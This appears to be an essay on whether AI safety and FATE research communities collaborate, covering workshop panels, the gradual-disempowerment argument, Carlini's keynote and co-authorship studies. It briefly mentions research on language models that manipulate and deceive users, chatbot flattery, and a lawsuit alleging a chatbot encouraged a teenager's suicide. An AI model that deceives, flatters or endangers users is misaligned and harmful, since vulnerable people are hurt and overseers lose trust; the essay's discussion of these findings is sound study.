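*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2026), published at ICML, provides evidence on whether developers now measure what the framework recommends. It covers bias, fairness, privacy, environmental impact and labour, which are close to the framework's categories. The researchers examined 186 reports that developers had released with their models and 248 evaluations by other people, and interviewed developers. The paper describes developers' reporting as sparse and often superficial. These gaps are serious because outsiders cannot easily replace missing information about energy or labour by testing the finished model.

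Researchers have also worked on many of the questions in *Foundational Challenges*, though it is harder to tell whether the agenda influenced them. MIRI's governance team studied one of these questions in a 2026 paper, whether spreading training across many sites would defeat controls on computing power. The unlearning workshop at ICML in 2025 covered another, how to remove particular knowledge from a model. Anwar and colleagues also asked how a constitution's principles affect a model's judgments, a question researchers had still not settled in 2025.

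Some of these researchers would have chosen the same subjects anyway. The agenda has 214 questions on almost every aspect of language models, so a good deal of later work was bound to overlap with it. Personal connections are slightly better evidence of influence. Ben Bucknall, who helped organise the first technical governance workshop in 2025, had commented on a draft of *Foundational Challenges*, so he knew the agenda. But he was already publishing on governance at the first SoLaR, four months before the agenda appeared.

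## Did the workshops treat artificial general intelligence as a shared concern?

SoLaR's organisers put artificial general intelligence (AGI) on the programme twice, as the subject of a panel in 2024 and of an invited talk in 2025. Neither year's call for papers listed AGI as a topic, and no paper accepted in 2024 mentioned it in the title. Researchers argued more sharply about AGI elsewhere at COLM in 2025 and in position papers, where they disputed whether work on future systems takes attention away from harms that AI already causes.

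### The 2024 panel

According to NeurIPS, the panel was to discuss whether it is socially responsible to keep pursuing "AGI-like, more capable and more general-purpose" language models. The organisers thought the question timely because several leading AI companies had made such models their explicit goal.

The question suited a mixed audience because people from both communities could give the same answer for different reasons. A FATE researcher might oppose pursuing AGI because of its energy use and reliance on badly paid data workers. A safety researcher might oppose it because nobody yet knows how to control a system much more capable than its supervisors. But the wording combined several questions. A model that gives better medical advice in Zulu is more capable without being more general, and someone could welcome it while opposing AGI.

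A video of the panel exists, but nobody seems to have published the panel's answers in writing. The hosts of the muckrAIkers podcast called it "a spicy SoLaR panel" in *NeurIPS 2024 Wrapped* (2024), an episode from eight days later, and spent almost 17 minutes on it, longer than on any other subject. The panellists apparently disagreed, but it is unclear whether the split was between safety researchers and FATE researchers.

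### Duvenaud's argument about institutions

David Duvenaud's talk at SoLaR in October 2025 was titled "Alignment is Not Enough: Anticipating Post-AGI Power-Seeking by Institutions and States". Safety researchers usually use "power-seeking" to describe an AI system that gathers resources or influence as a means to its goals, but Duvenaud applied the term to governments and other organisations.

SoLaR's programme gives only the title, but Duvenaud had already made a closely related argument in print. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which he wrote with Jan Kulveit, the SoLaR organiser David Krueger and three others, is about how people could lose control of their societies without any sudden takeover by machines. ICML published a version as a position paper, *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). The argument has five steps:

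1. People keep institutions working for them in two ways. They have explicit controls, such as voting and choosing what to buy. They also have implicit influence, because companies need workers and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers.
2. AI becomes a cheaper or better alternative to people in more and more of these roles. Each replacement may be sensible in itself.
3. Institutions that replace people outcompete those that do not, so it is hard for any of them to hold back.
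4. Institutions that no longer need people have less reason to serve them. The explicit controls weaken as well, since people without wages have little influence as customers.
5. Losses in one area spread to others. Companies that need few workers can use their wealth to shape politics and culture, which makes it harder for voters to reverse the change.

Suppose a government gets 80% of its revenue from taxes on workers and 20% from taxes on companies' profits. A general strike threatens most of its revenue. If AI takes over most of the work and the proportions reverse, a strike by the remaining workers threatens only a fifth of its revenue. Citizens can still vote, but the government has much less to lose by ignoring them between elections, or by making their votes count for less.

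This could happen even if every AI system did as it was told. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that even if developers could align AGIs with particular people or groups, civilisation might still head towards outcomes nobody wants, probably "growth for growth's sake". An obedient army of machines might make matters worse, because a ruler would no longer depend on the loyalty of soldiers. Testing the machines for alignment would not reveal this problem.

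The argument is therefore as much about labour, accountability and the distribution of power as about models, and FATE researchers have long studied all three. Kulveit and colleagues generalised earlier work, including a 2018 paper by Joseph Stiglitz and Anton Korinek, the economist who spoke at the first SoLaR. *Foundational Challenges* made a similar point about skilled employees' leverage over their employers.

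Most of the steps are factual claims, and some are open to doubt, including a historical one. According to Rob Wiblin's introduction to the interview, Duvenaud thinks democracy came from competitive pressure rather than moral enlightenment, because countries that educated their citizens and gave them political power had stronger armies and more productive economies. If moral argument mattered more than he thinks, people's rights might outlast their economic usefulness. Pensioners are some evidence for this, since governments still pay them and compete for their votes after they stop working. But pensioners live among workers who expect to retire, so they are weak evidence about a society in which hardly anyone works.

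Another doubtful assumption is that AI will keep improving while all this happens. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, points out that they share this assumption. If mass unemployment led voters to restrict AI while they still could, the process could stop at the second step. Gradual change gives people time to react, though each stage may be too small to alarm them.

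Kulveit and colleagues wanted more research and data, international coordination, comprehensive regulation and major social interventions. Duvenaud also helped organize a workshop on life after AGI in July 2025, and the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop* reports his view that speculation about the subject should be grounded in evidence. Economists could already gather some of that evidence, for instance by tracking how much each government's revenue depends on wages, and the figures would be useful even if AGI never arrived.

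### The objection that present harms lose out

In the show of hands at COLM, only one researcher, from Brown University, doubted that AI would take over everything of economic importance. The presenter said the talk was probably not for them, but the researcher stayed. CNTR's account does not name the presenter, and its criticism applies to a whole kind of research.

The researcher valued the chance to think about future harms but wrote that it "sometimes comes at the cost of ignoring the present". The researcher's examples of present harms included the use of AI in immigration enforcement, the American government's centralisation of personal data, and apps that turn photographs of real people into fake nudes.

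This complaint combines a factual claim with the question of whether present harms should come first. The claim, a familiar one, is that work on future systems reduces work on present harms. The researcher gives examples of neglected problems but no figures on where people or money have gone. Present harms have identifiable victims, which is a strong reason to act on them, but that doesn't mean nobody should prepare for future harms that would be hard to reverse.

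The exchange with the presenter was about who gets to decide. A talk on governing society after AGI concerns everyone, including people who doubt that AGI is coming. If only believers are welcome, they alone will choose the problems and remedies. They will also miss useful criticism, since a sceptic who studies police departments may know more than they do about how institutions use technology against people.

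The two sides are closer on remedies than the exchange suggests. The researcher, like Kulveit and colleagues, wanted stronger regulation, and complained about companies that claim to be responsible while lobbying against oversight.

### Carlini's case for working on both

In his keynote at the same conference, Nicholas Carlini addressed the same objection, though he was not replying to that criticism. A month later he published an extended version of the talk, *Are large language models worth it?* (Carlini, 2025), with some passages as he wished he had said them. He acknowledged that he works at Anthropic and would benefit financially if language models succeed.

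Carlini used the analogy of a protest outside a coal-fired power station. Neighbours complain about soot, and people from further away complain about climate change. Counter-protesters want the electricity whatever the consequences for anyone else. Carlini thought the neighbours and the climate protesters were natural allies, and that researchers worried about present harms from AI and those worried about future harms should be allies too.

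The analogy works best when one measure deals with both problems. Closing the power station would stop the soot and the carbon dioxide, but a filter on the chimney might remove only the soot. Carlini gave three reasons to think that the two kinds of work on AI need not compete:

- **Where new researchers would come from.** He wanted to recruit people who were making models more capable, and did not want to move anyone from present harms to future ones or the other way round.
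- **Skills.** Researchers are not interchangeable. Carlini said that he did not know how to think about economics, for example, and left the effects of AI on jobs to people who did.
- **Shared benefits.** For now, he thought, progress on any one harm helps on balance with the others, because the field is so far from taking even sensible precautions.

To support the first point, he went through that year's COLM papers and estimated that about 80% were about making language models better. About 20% were related to safety on a generous count and about 10% on a stricter one, and the proportions had been much the same in 2024. If one in eight of the papers on improving models had been about risks instead, the share of papers about risks would have risen by ten percentage points, as much as the entire stricter count. This was a quick tally at one conference, but it suggests that safety and FATE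 researchers have more to gain from recruiting outsiders than from competing with each other.

The third reason holds for some harms. In a 2024 SoLaR paper, Marcus Williams and colleagues studied manipulation and deception by models trained on users' feedback. This problem concerns both safety researchers, who want to know how a model comes to deceive people, and FATE researchers, who want to know which users suffer. Carlini spoke about a similar problem, chatbots' tendency to flatter and agree with their users, and described a lawsuit in which parents allege that ChatGPT encouraged their 16-year-old son to kill himself. Understanding better why models tell people what they want to hear could protect vulnerable users now and make more capable systems easier to supervise later.

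Carlini also accepted that the two groups' interests might diverge. Some people who fear extinction want every computer chip to report its calculations to a government, so that nobody could secretly train a dangerous model. He thought this would be reasonable if the danger were real, but otherwise an extreme invasion of privacy. In *Imagining Dystopias*, CNTR's summary of the talk reports him as saying that progress on any of the risks helps with the others, but omits the "for now" from his written version.

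At least one listener came away more interested in present harms. In UMass AISec's *Thoughts on COLM 2025* (2025), a jailbreak researcher wrote that the talk had made them think researchers might need to study how models gradually influence people's decisions, emotions and beliefs, instead of concentrating on extreme requests such as instructions for a bomb.

CNTR's researchers liked the call for cooperation but objected that it treated the two fields as equals. They argued that billionaires who profit from AI were funding work on existential risk, while the American government was cutting the budgets of institutions that do much of the sociotechnical research. "People who have to imagine dystopias are not living in them," they wrote. They welcomed Humanity AI, a five-year, $500 million programme that ten philanthropic leaders, including the Ford and MacArthur foundations, had just launched.

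This is the more serious objection, because Carlini's points about people do not apply to money. An economist cannot easily become a specialist in cyber security, but a foundation can spend the same dollar on either field. Unequal funding also affects who chooses the questions. But a funder persuaded to support one field does not always take the money from the other. The donor fund that supported Lazar's sociotechnical research at MINT Lab also backs work on existential risk. Testing the claim properly would require data on how grants and jobs in each field have changed, which neither Carlini nor CNTR's researchers provided.

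How much effort future risks deserve also depends on how capable models become. Carlini said that if progress stopped within a year or so, he would advise against working on the more speculative risks, but if models could do any task a person can within two years, those risks would deserve much more attention. He found both outcomes plausible and did not know which to expect.

He suggested writing down conditional commitments in advance. For example, someone might support releasing models openly as long as the models cannot easily help a person make something as harmful as a nuclear weapon. People who think models will never be able to do this can agree to the same statement as people who expect it soon. A workshop could use this method to reach agreement between researchers who disagree about the future, and leave a record that others could check.

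### Should AGI be the goal?

Duvenaud and Carlini both considered what to do if very capable AI arrives. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul et al., 2025) objected to aiming for AGI. This position paper appeared in the same ICML proceedings as the one on gradual disempowerment. Its co-authors include Avijit Ghosh, who helped lead the *Evaluating Evaluations* workshop, and Jacob Metcalf and Andrew Smart, who helped run the FAccT session on sociotechnical AI safety.

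They described six traps that make it harder for researchers to choose good goals, and argued that talk of AGI makes each of them worse:

| Trap | How talk of AGI contributes |
|---|---|
| Illusion of consensus | People use the term as though they agreed on its meaning |
| Supercharging bad science | Vague concepts lead to claims that nobody can properly test |
| Presuming value-neutrality | "Intelligence" sounds purely technical but involves judgments about which abilities are desirable |
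| Goal lottery | Incentives or luck can decide the goal, as when a company defines AGI by economic value |
| Generality debt | Developers put off deciding what a system is for, because it is supposed to do everything |
| Normalised exclusion | Affected communities, other disciplines and researchers without much computing power have little say |

The trap of bad science concerns facts, because researchers cannot establish whether a system has reached a goal they have not defined. The goal lottery concerns priorities and extends Sara Hooker's idea of a hardware lottery, which Anwar and colleagues had also borrowed. Exclusion concerns who gets to decide. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues mention reports that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed to count AGI as achieved only when OpenAI's systems could generate at least $100 billion in profits, a definition few people outside the two companies would have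 chosen.

They recommended that researchers set specific goals, pursue many at once, and involve more communities and disciplines in choosing them. If the field must have a single goal, they proposed supporting and benefiting human beings, which is close to what Kulveit and colleagues fear institutions will stop doing.

One reply is to keep AGI as the goal and define it better. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues discussed a 2023 proposal by Morris and colleagues, who separated disagreements about goals, predictions and risks and suggested a scale similar to the official levels of driving automation. Regulators could then link particular risks to particular levels. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues conceded that such work might avoid some of the traps, and could not rule out a version of AGI that avoided them all. But they thought that a unifying goal would still displace other goals, and that the term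 had become so loaded that even a careful definition would not prevent hype.

Their case is stronger against AGI as a goal than as a subject of research. Many of the traps also exist without it. Kirk and colleagues had made much the same complaint about "alignment" at the first SoLaR, so dropping the term AGI would not by itself make researchers more precise. If companies pursue AGI anyway, someone has to study what would happen if they came close. Kulveit and colleagues did not need a precise definition of AGI, because they argued that people could lose influence without any single transformative advance. A researcher can oppose the pursuit of AGI, as some of SoLaR's panellists may have done, and still study its likely effects on workers and voters.

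### The dispute in late 2026

Progress has continued. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. Mazeika and colleagues reported a best score of 2.5% in October 2025, the month of the COLM talks, and Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. Agents are still far from replacing all freelance work, but the increase makes Carlini's first possibility look much less likely.

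Present harms have grown too. The European Union's ban on nudification apps, one of the CNTR researcher's examples, began to apply on 2 December 2026. In November, CyberScoop reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had described "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI tools. A year earlier, Carlini expected that the worst of such attacks were still to come. He cited CyberGym, a test from Dawn Song's group in which models look for known flaws in about a thousand programs. The best model had found about 13% of them when the group wrote its paper, and a newer one found 66% when allowed thirty attempts. AI-assisted hacking was already causing harm within a year of when people took it up in 2025 as a future problem.

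## Did the workshops lead the two communities to work together?

Nobody seems to have measured this directly. Studies from 2025 and 2026 found that safety and FATE researchers still mostly wrote papers with co-authors from their own community. But these studies covered whole fields, and none followed the people who attended SoLaR or the Stanford workshop.

### What would count as success

According to NeurIPS, SoLaR's organisers wanted to promote "collaboration and dialogue" in 2024, so it is fair to look for both. The best sign of collaboration would be a joint paper by researchers from both communities who had each previously worked in only one, because writing a paper takes months and each author has to accept the other's reasoning. Shared methods would also be good evidence, for instance if safety researchers began to interview people harmed by a system. Citations are easier to count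 but can be passing mentions or rebuttals. Repeated participation is weaker evidence still, since people may return mainly to see colleagues from their own field.

A list of speakers doesn't show whether the two communities worked together. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) uses the term "compartmentalized coexistence" for communities that share a venue but talk past each other. A workshop like that can have the same programme as one where the communities debated each other's ideas. Deborah Raji and Andy Zou both spoke at the first SoLaR, but the programme doesn't show whether either stayed for the other's talk.

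### Who writes papers with whom

*Mind the Gap!*, which Roytburg and Miller released in December 2025 and published in conference proceedings the following July, is about co-authorship. They found their 6,442 papers by searching 102,329 for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then having a language model discard those whose main topic was neither. Each remaining paper got a score:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{safety keywords}}{\text{safety keywords} + \text{ethics keywords}}$$

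A score of 1 means pure safety, 0 means pure ethics, and anything in between is mixed. Roytburg and Miller scored authors the same way, using all their papers, and linked any two who had written a paper together. They left out authors with only one paper.

They found that 83.1% of co-authorship links were between people in the same community. If people had chosen co-authors without regard to community, the figure would have been about half. Of the links involving a safety researcher, 73.5% were to another safety researcher. For ethics researchers, the figure was 68.2%.

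The connections between the communities also depended on a few people. One can usually get from a safety researcher to an ethics researcher through a chain of co-authors, and 58% of the shortest chains passed through the best-connected 1% of authors, about 46 people. But a few prolific authors connect almost everyone in science, so Roytburg and Miller also shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random and measured again:

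| | Real labels | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest chains through the best-connected 1% | 58.0% | 52.9% |
| Shortest chains through the best-connected 5% | 88.1% | 86.4% |
| Safety–ethics pairs within five steps of each other | 16.9% | 21.5% |

Two arbitrary groups would have depended on the same people almost as much. The last row is better evidence of a divide, because pairs from different communities were harder to connect than expected by chance. But only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers were within five steps of each other, compared with 23.6% of pairs of safety researchers. Ethics researchers were slightly better connected to safety researchers than to one another, so the loose connections among ethics researchers may explain part of the apparent gap between the communities.

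### Could the labels create part of the divide?

They probably do. Just over half of the authors in the network had mixed scores, so one would expect a large third group, but the published percentages seem to leave no room for one. Suppose there are 100 links between safety and ethics researchers. For 73.5% of safety researchers' links to stay within safety, there must be about 277 links between safety researchers. The same reasoning gives about 214 between ethics researchers. The share of links within a community is then

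$$\frac{277 + 214}{277 + 214 + 100} \approx 83.1\%$$

which is exactly the published figure. It appears that Roytburg and Miller either left mixed authors out of this calculation or assigned each of them to the nearer side. Their paper does not say which.

Leaving out mixed authors or assigning them to the nearer side would hide some of the collaboration between the two communities. For example, a fairness researcher might write one paper on bias and then two on jailbreaks with a safety researcher. If each paper matches three keywords from a single list, the fairness researcher's score is $(0+3+3)/9 \approx 0.67$. The first choice would remove this collaboration from the count, and the second would record it as two safety researchers working together.

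A more general problem is that co-authors are labeled partly by the papers they wrote together, so their labels will tend to match. Comparing the result with shuffled labels doesn't correct for this, because shuffling breaks the connection between people's labels and their papers. It would be better to label people by their earlier papers and then see whom they wrote with next.

The answer also depends on who counts as a safety researcher. *Whose Safety?* (Silva 2026, written with Serena Oduro) re-sorted 4,317 of the same papers using a narrower definition of safety, centred on highly capable systems. Of the papers that Roytburg and Miller had classed as ethics, 81.1% stayed in that category, but only 27.3% of their safety papers were still classed as safety. Nearly all the other safety papers were reclassified as being about the reliability of ordinary models, machine learning in general,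 or ethics.

So a good part of the measured gap may be between FATE researchers and engineers who wouldn't call themselves AI safety researchers. Silva's percentages don't apply directly to the network, though, because they concern the language model's categories and the network was based on keyword scores.

I doubt that better labels would make the divide disappear.

 Silva's own data, on 69,290 papers from ten conferences, show the two fields using very different methods:

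| Share of papers using each method or type of evidence | Safety | Ethics |
|---|---|---|
| Automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Analysis of a model's internals | 37.6% | 2.2% |
| Attacks | 21.4% | 3.5% |
| Studies of people | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| Audits | 0.4% | 4.9% |

Silva also found that 10.6% of safety papers from 2020 to 2022 mentioned harm to people or social groups in their abstracts, compared with 11.3% from 2023 to 2025, when most of the joint workshops took place. The share hardly changed, though the sorting rules kept it low in both periods by placing most research on social bias in ethics.

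### Do the two fields discuss each other's work?

People can learn from another field without writing papers with anyone in it. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh looked for this in 3,555 papers, about half from FAccT and AIES and half from safety researchers. They included safety preprints, which matters because much safety research never appears at a conference. A language model read the full texts, where available, and scored each paper from 1 to 4 on how seriously it engaged with the other field's positions and on how far it combined the two fields' concerns. Scores of 3 and 4 counted as high:

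| Name for the result | Engagement | Combination | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 3,373 |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Low | High | 72 |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 59 |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 32 |

Three-quarters of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers never referred to the other field. Ethics papers were over four times as likely as safety papers to challenge the other field, for example by arguing that talk of future catastrophe obscures present harm.

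"Disengagement", which Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe as a deliberate refusal to engage, is a harsh name for the largest group, because a low score shows only that the discussion is missing. Someone who has found a better way to interpret a network's internal activity may have no particular reason to discuss hiring discrimination. The scores are also somewhat uncertain. When the researchers scored 272 papers themselves, their agreement with the model was only fair to moderate, and it improved after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores.

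They also set aside "sociotechnical AI safety" as a category because they found its practical meaning unclear. The Stanford workshop was about sociotechnical AI safety, so the study can't show whether this approach in particular brought the fields closer.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh conclude that the fields overlap most directly on value alignment. About 31% of the bridging papers dealt with moral reasoning and values, compared with 10% of the disengaged papers. Value alignment is also the subject of SoLaR's papers on whose preferences a model learns. None of the 59 bridging papers dealt with robustness to attacks, so SoLaR's 2023 best paper was more unusual in connecting a method of attack with the neglect of certain languages.

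### People who came back

A few people appear in the programmes in different roles from one year to the next. NeurIPS lists Yejin Choi as an invited speaker in 2023, and Choi helped to organise the workshop in 2024. Hannah Rose Kirk presented the poster on "alignment" as an empty signifier in 2023 and gave an invited talk in 2024 (NeurIPS, *Invited Talk 5 (Hannah Rose Kirk)*).

SoLaR gave Choi and Kirk larger roles over time, but neither case shows that it changed their research. Choi had helped run the workshop on AI and moral philosophy the day before the first SoLaR, and Kirk's poster already applied political theory to how developers collect alignment data.

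Other collaborations are just as hard to credit to the workshops. Markus Anderljung, who studies frontier AI, and Rumman Chowdhury, who studies accountability, had a joint paper at the technical governance workshop in 2025. They had already worked with eight other people on a 2023 SoLaR poster about outside scrutiny of language models. SoLaR's organisers wanted lasting collaborations like this one, but the team must have formed before the first workshop, because it had to submit the poster beforehand.

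Jan Kulveit had a poster at SoLaR in 2023 and later wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* with the SoLaR organiser David Krueger and others. Even if they met through that poster, both are safety researchers, so their collaboration would not show that SoLaR brought the two communities together. Faiza Khattak co-wrote two SoLaR posters on bias and stereotypes, and ten weeks later was a contact for the AAAI workshop on responsible language models, which did not list alignment as a topic. Its organisers had probably planned it before SoLaR, so the omission isn't evidence that SoLaR failed.

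An author's account of how a paper began would be more informative. Solaiman and colleagues gave one for their framework, but the framework was about social impact rather than alignment, and they had held their workshops to develop it. Their account shows that a workshop can produce a large joint paper when that is its purpose.

### Why it is hard to show cause

People who chose to attend SoLaR were probably already interested in the other field. If they later wrote more joint papers than people who did not attend, they might have done so even without the workshop.

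Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues faced a similar problem in *Studying People to Study AI* (2026). They surveyed 93 safety and ethics researchers and interviewed 17, recruiting mainly through the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which invites both communities. Even in this group, technical researchers tended to collaborate less across disciplines and to place less value on research with human participants. Bo and colleagues acknowledged that people who agreed to an interview were probably already engaged with such research.

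Participants also described practical obstacles to studying people, including a lack of time, money and access to research subjects, and tension with their mentors and institutions. Introducing an engineer to a sociologist at a workshop doesn't remove these obstacles, so if the two never write a paper together, the reason may have nothing to do with how well the workshop went.

The records are also sparse. NeurIPS's page for Kirk's talk links to a video but has no abstract, and it doesn't show how many people came or what they asked. Conversations at posters usually aren't recorded.

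Roytburg and Miller give a single figure for 2020 to 2025, so it can't show whether people collaborated more after the workshops began. Their data also leave out the 2025 proceedings of NeurIPS and ICML, where some papers that began with a conversation in December 2023 might have appeared.

### A test that organisers could run

Organisers could compare authors whose papers they narrowly accepted with authors whose papers they narrowly rejected. Both groups wanted to take part, and which papers got in depended partly on luck, such as which two reviewers they were given. If the accepted authors wrote more joint papers over the next three years, the workshop would be a plausible cause.

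The researchers would need to label everyone by the papers they had written before the deadline, so that a later joint paper could not change an author's label. They would also need attendance records. Some rejected authors will attend anyway, and some accepted authors will stay at home, so the comparison understates the effect of being there. One can correct for this:

$$\text{effect of attending} = \frac{\text{difference in later joint papers}}{\text{difference in attendance}}$$

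Suppose 80% of accepted authors and 30% of rejected authors attended, and the share who later wrote a joint paper was 2.5 percentage points higher among accepted authors. The estimated effect of attending would then be $2.5/0.5 = 5$ percentage points. This assumes that acceptance affects joint papers only by leading people to attend. The assumption is more reasonable for SoLaR than for a major conference, because a non-archival paper helps an author's career less, but helpful reviews or a line on a CV could still have some effect.

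The main obstacle is size. Suppose that 5% of rejected authors and 10% of accepted authors went on to write a joint paper. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group would need about

$$\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2 \times (0.05 \times 0.95 + 0.10 \times 0.90)}{(0.10-0.05)^2} \approx 430$$

authors, and more in practice, because co-authors of the same paper are not independent. SoLaR accepted only 156 papers in three years, and most of their authors would not have been close to the cut-off. Several workshops would have to pool their confidential review scores, which they could do by giving them to one researcher under an agreement not to name anyone.

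Organisers could run an easier experiment by assigning poster positions at random, so that only some fairness researchers spend two hours beside a safety researcher. This would test only the effect of standing next to someone, but organisers could start at their next workshop without rejecting anyone or revealing any scores.

Roytburg and Miller recommend workshops and conference tracks that require technical and social scientists to write papers together, with reviewers from both groups. Joint papers submitted under this rule would not show that it had worked, because the rule requires them. Better evidence would be the same people writing another paper together when nobody required it.
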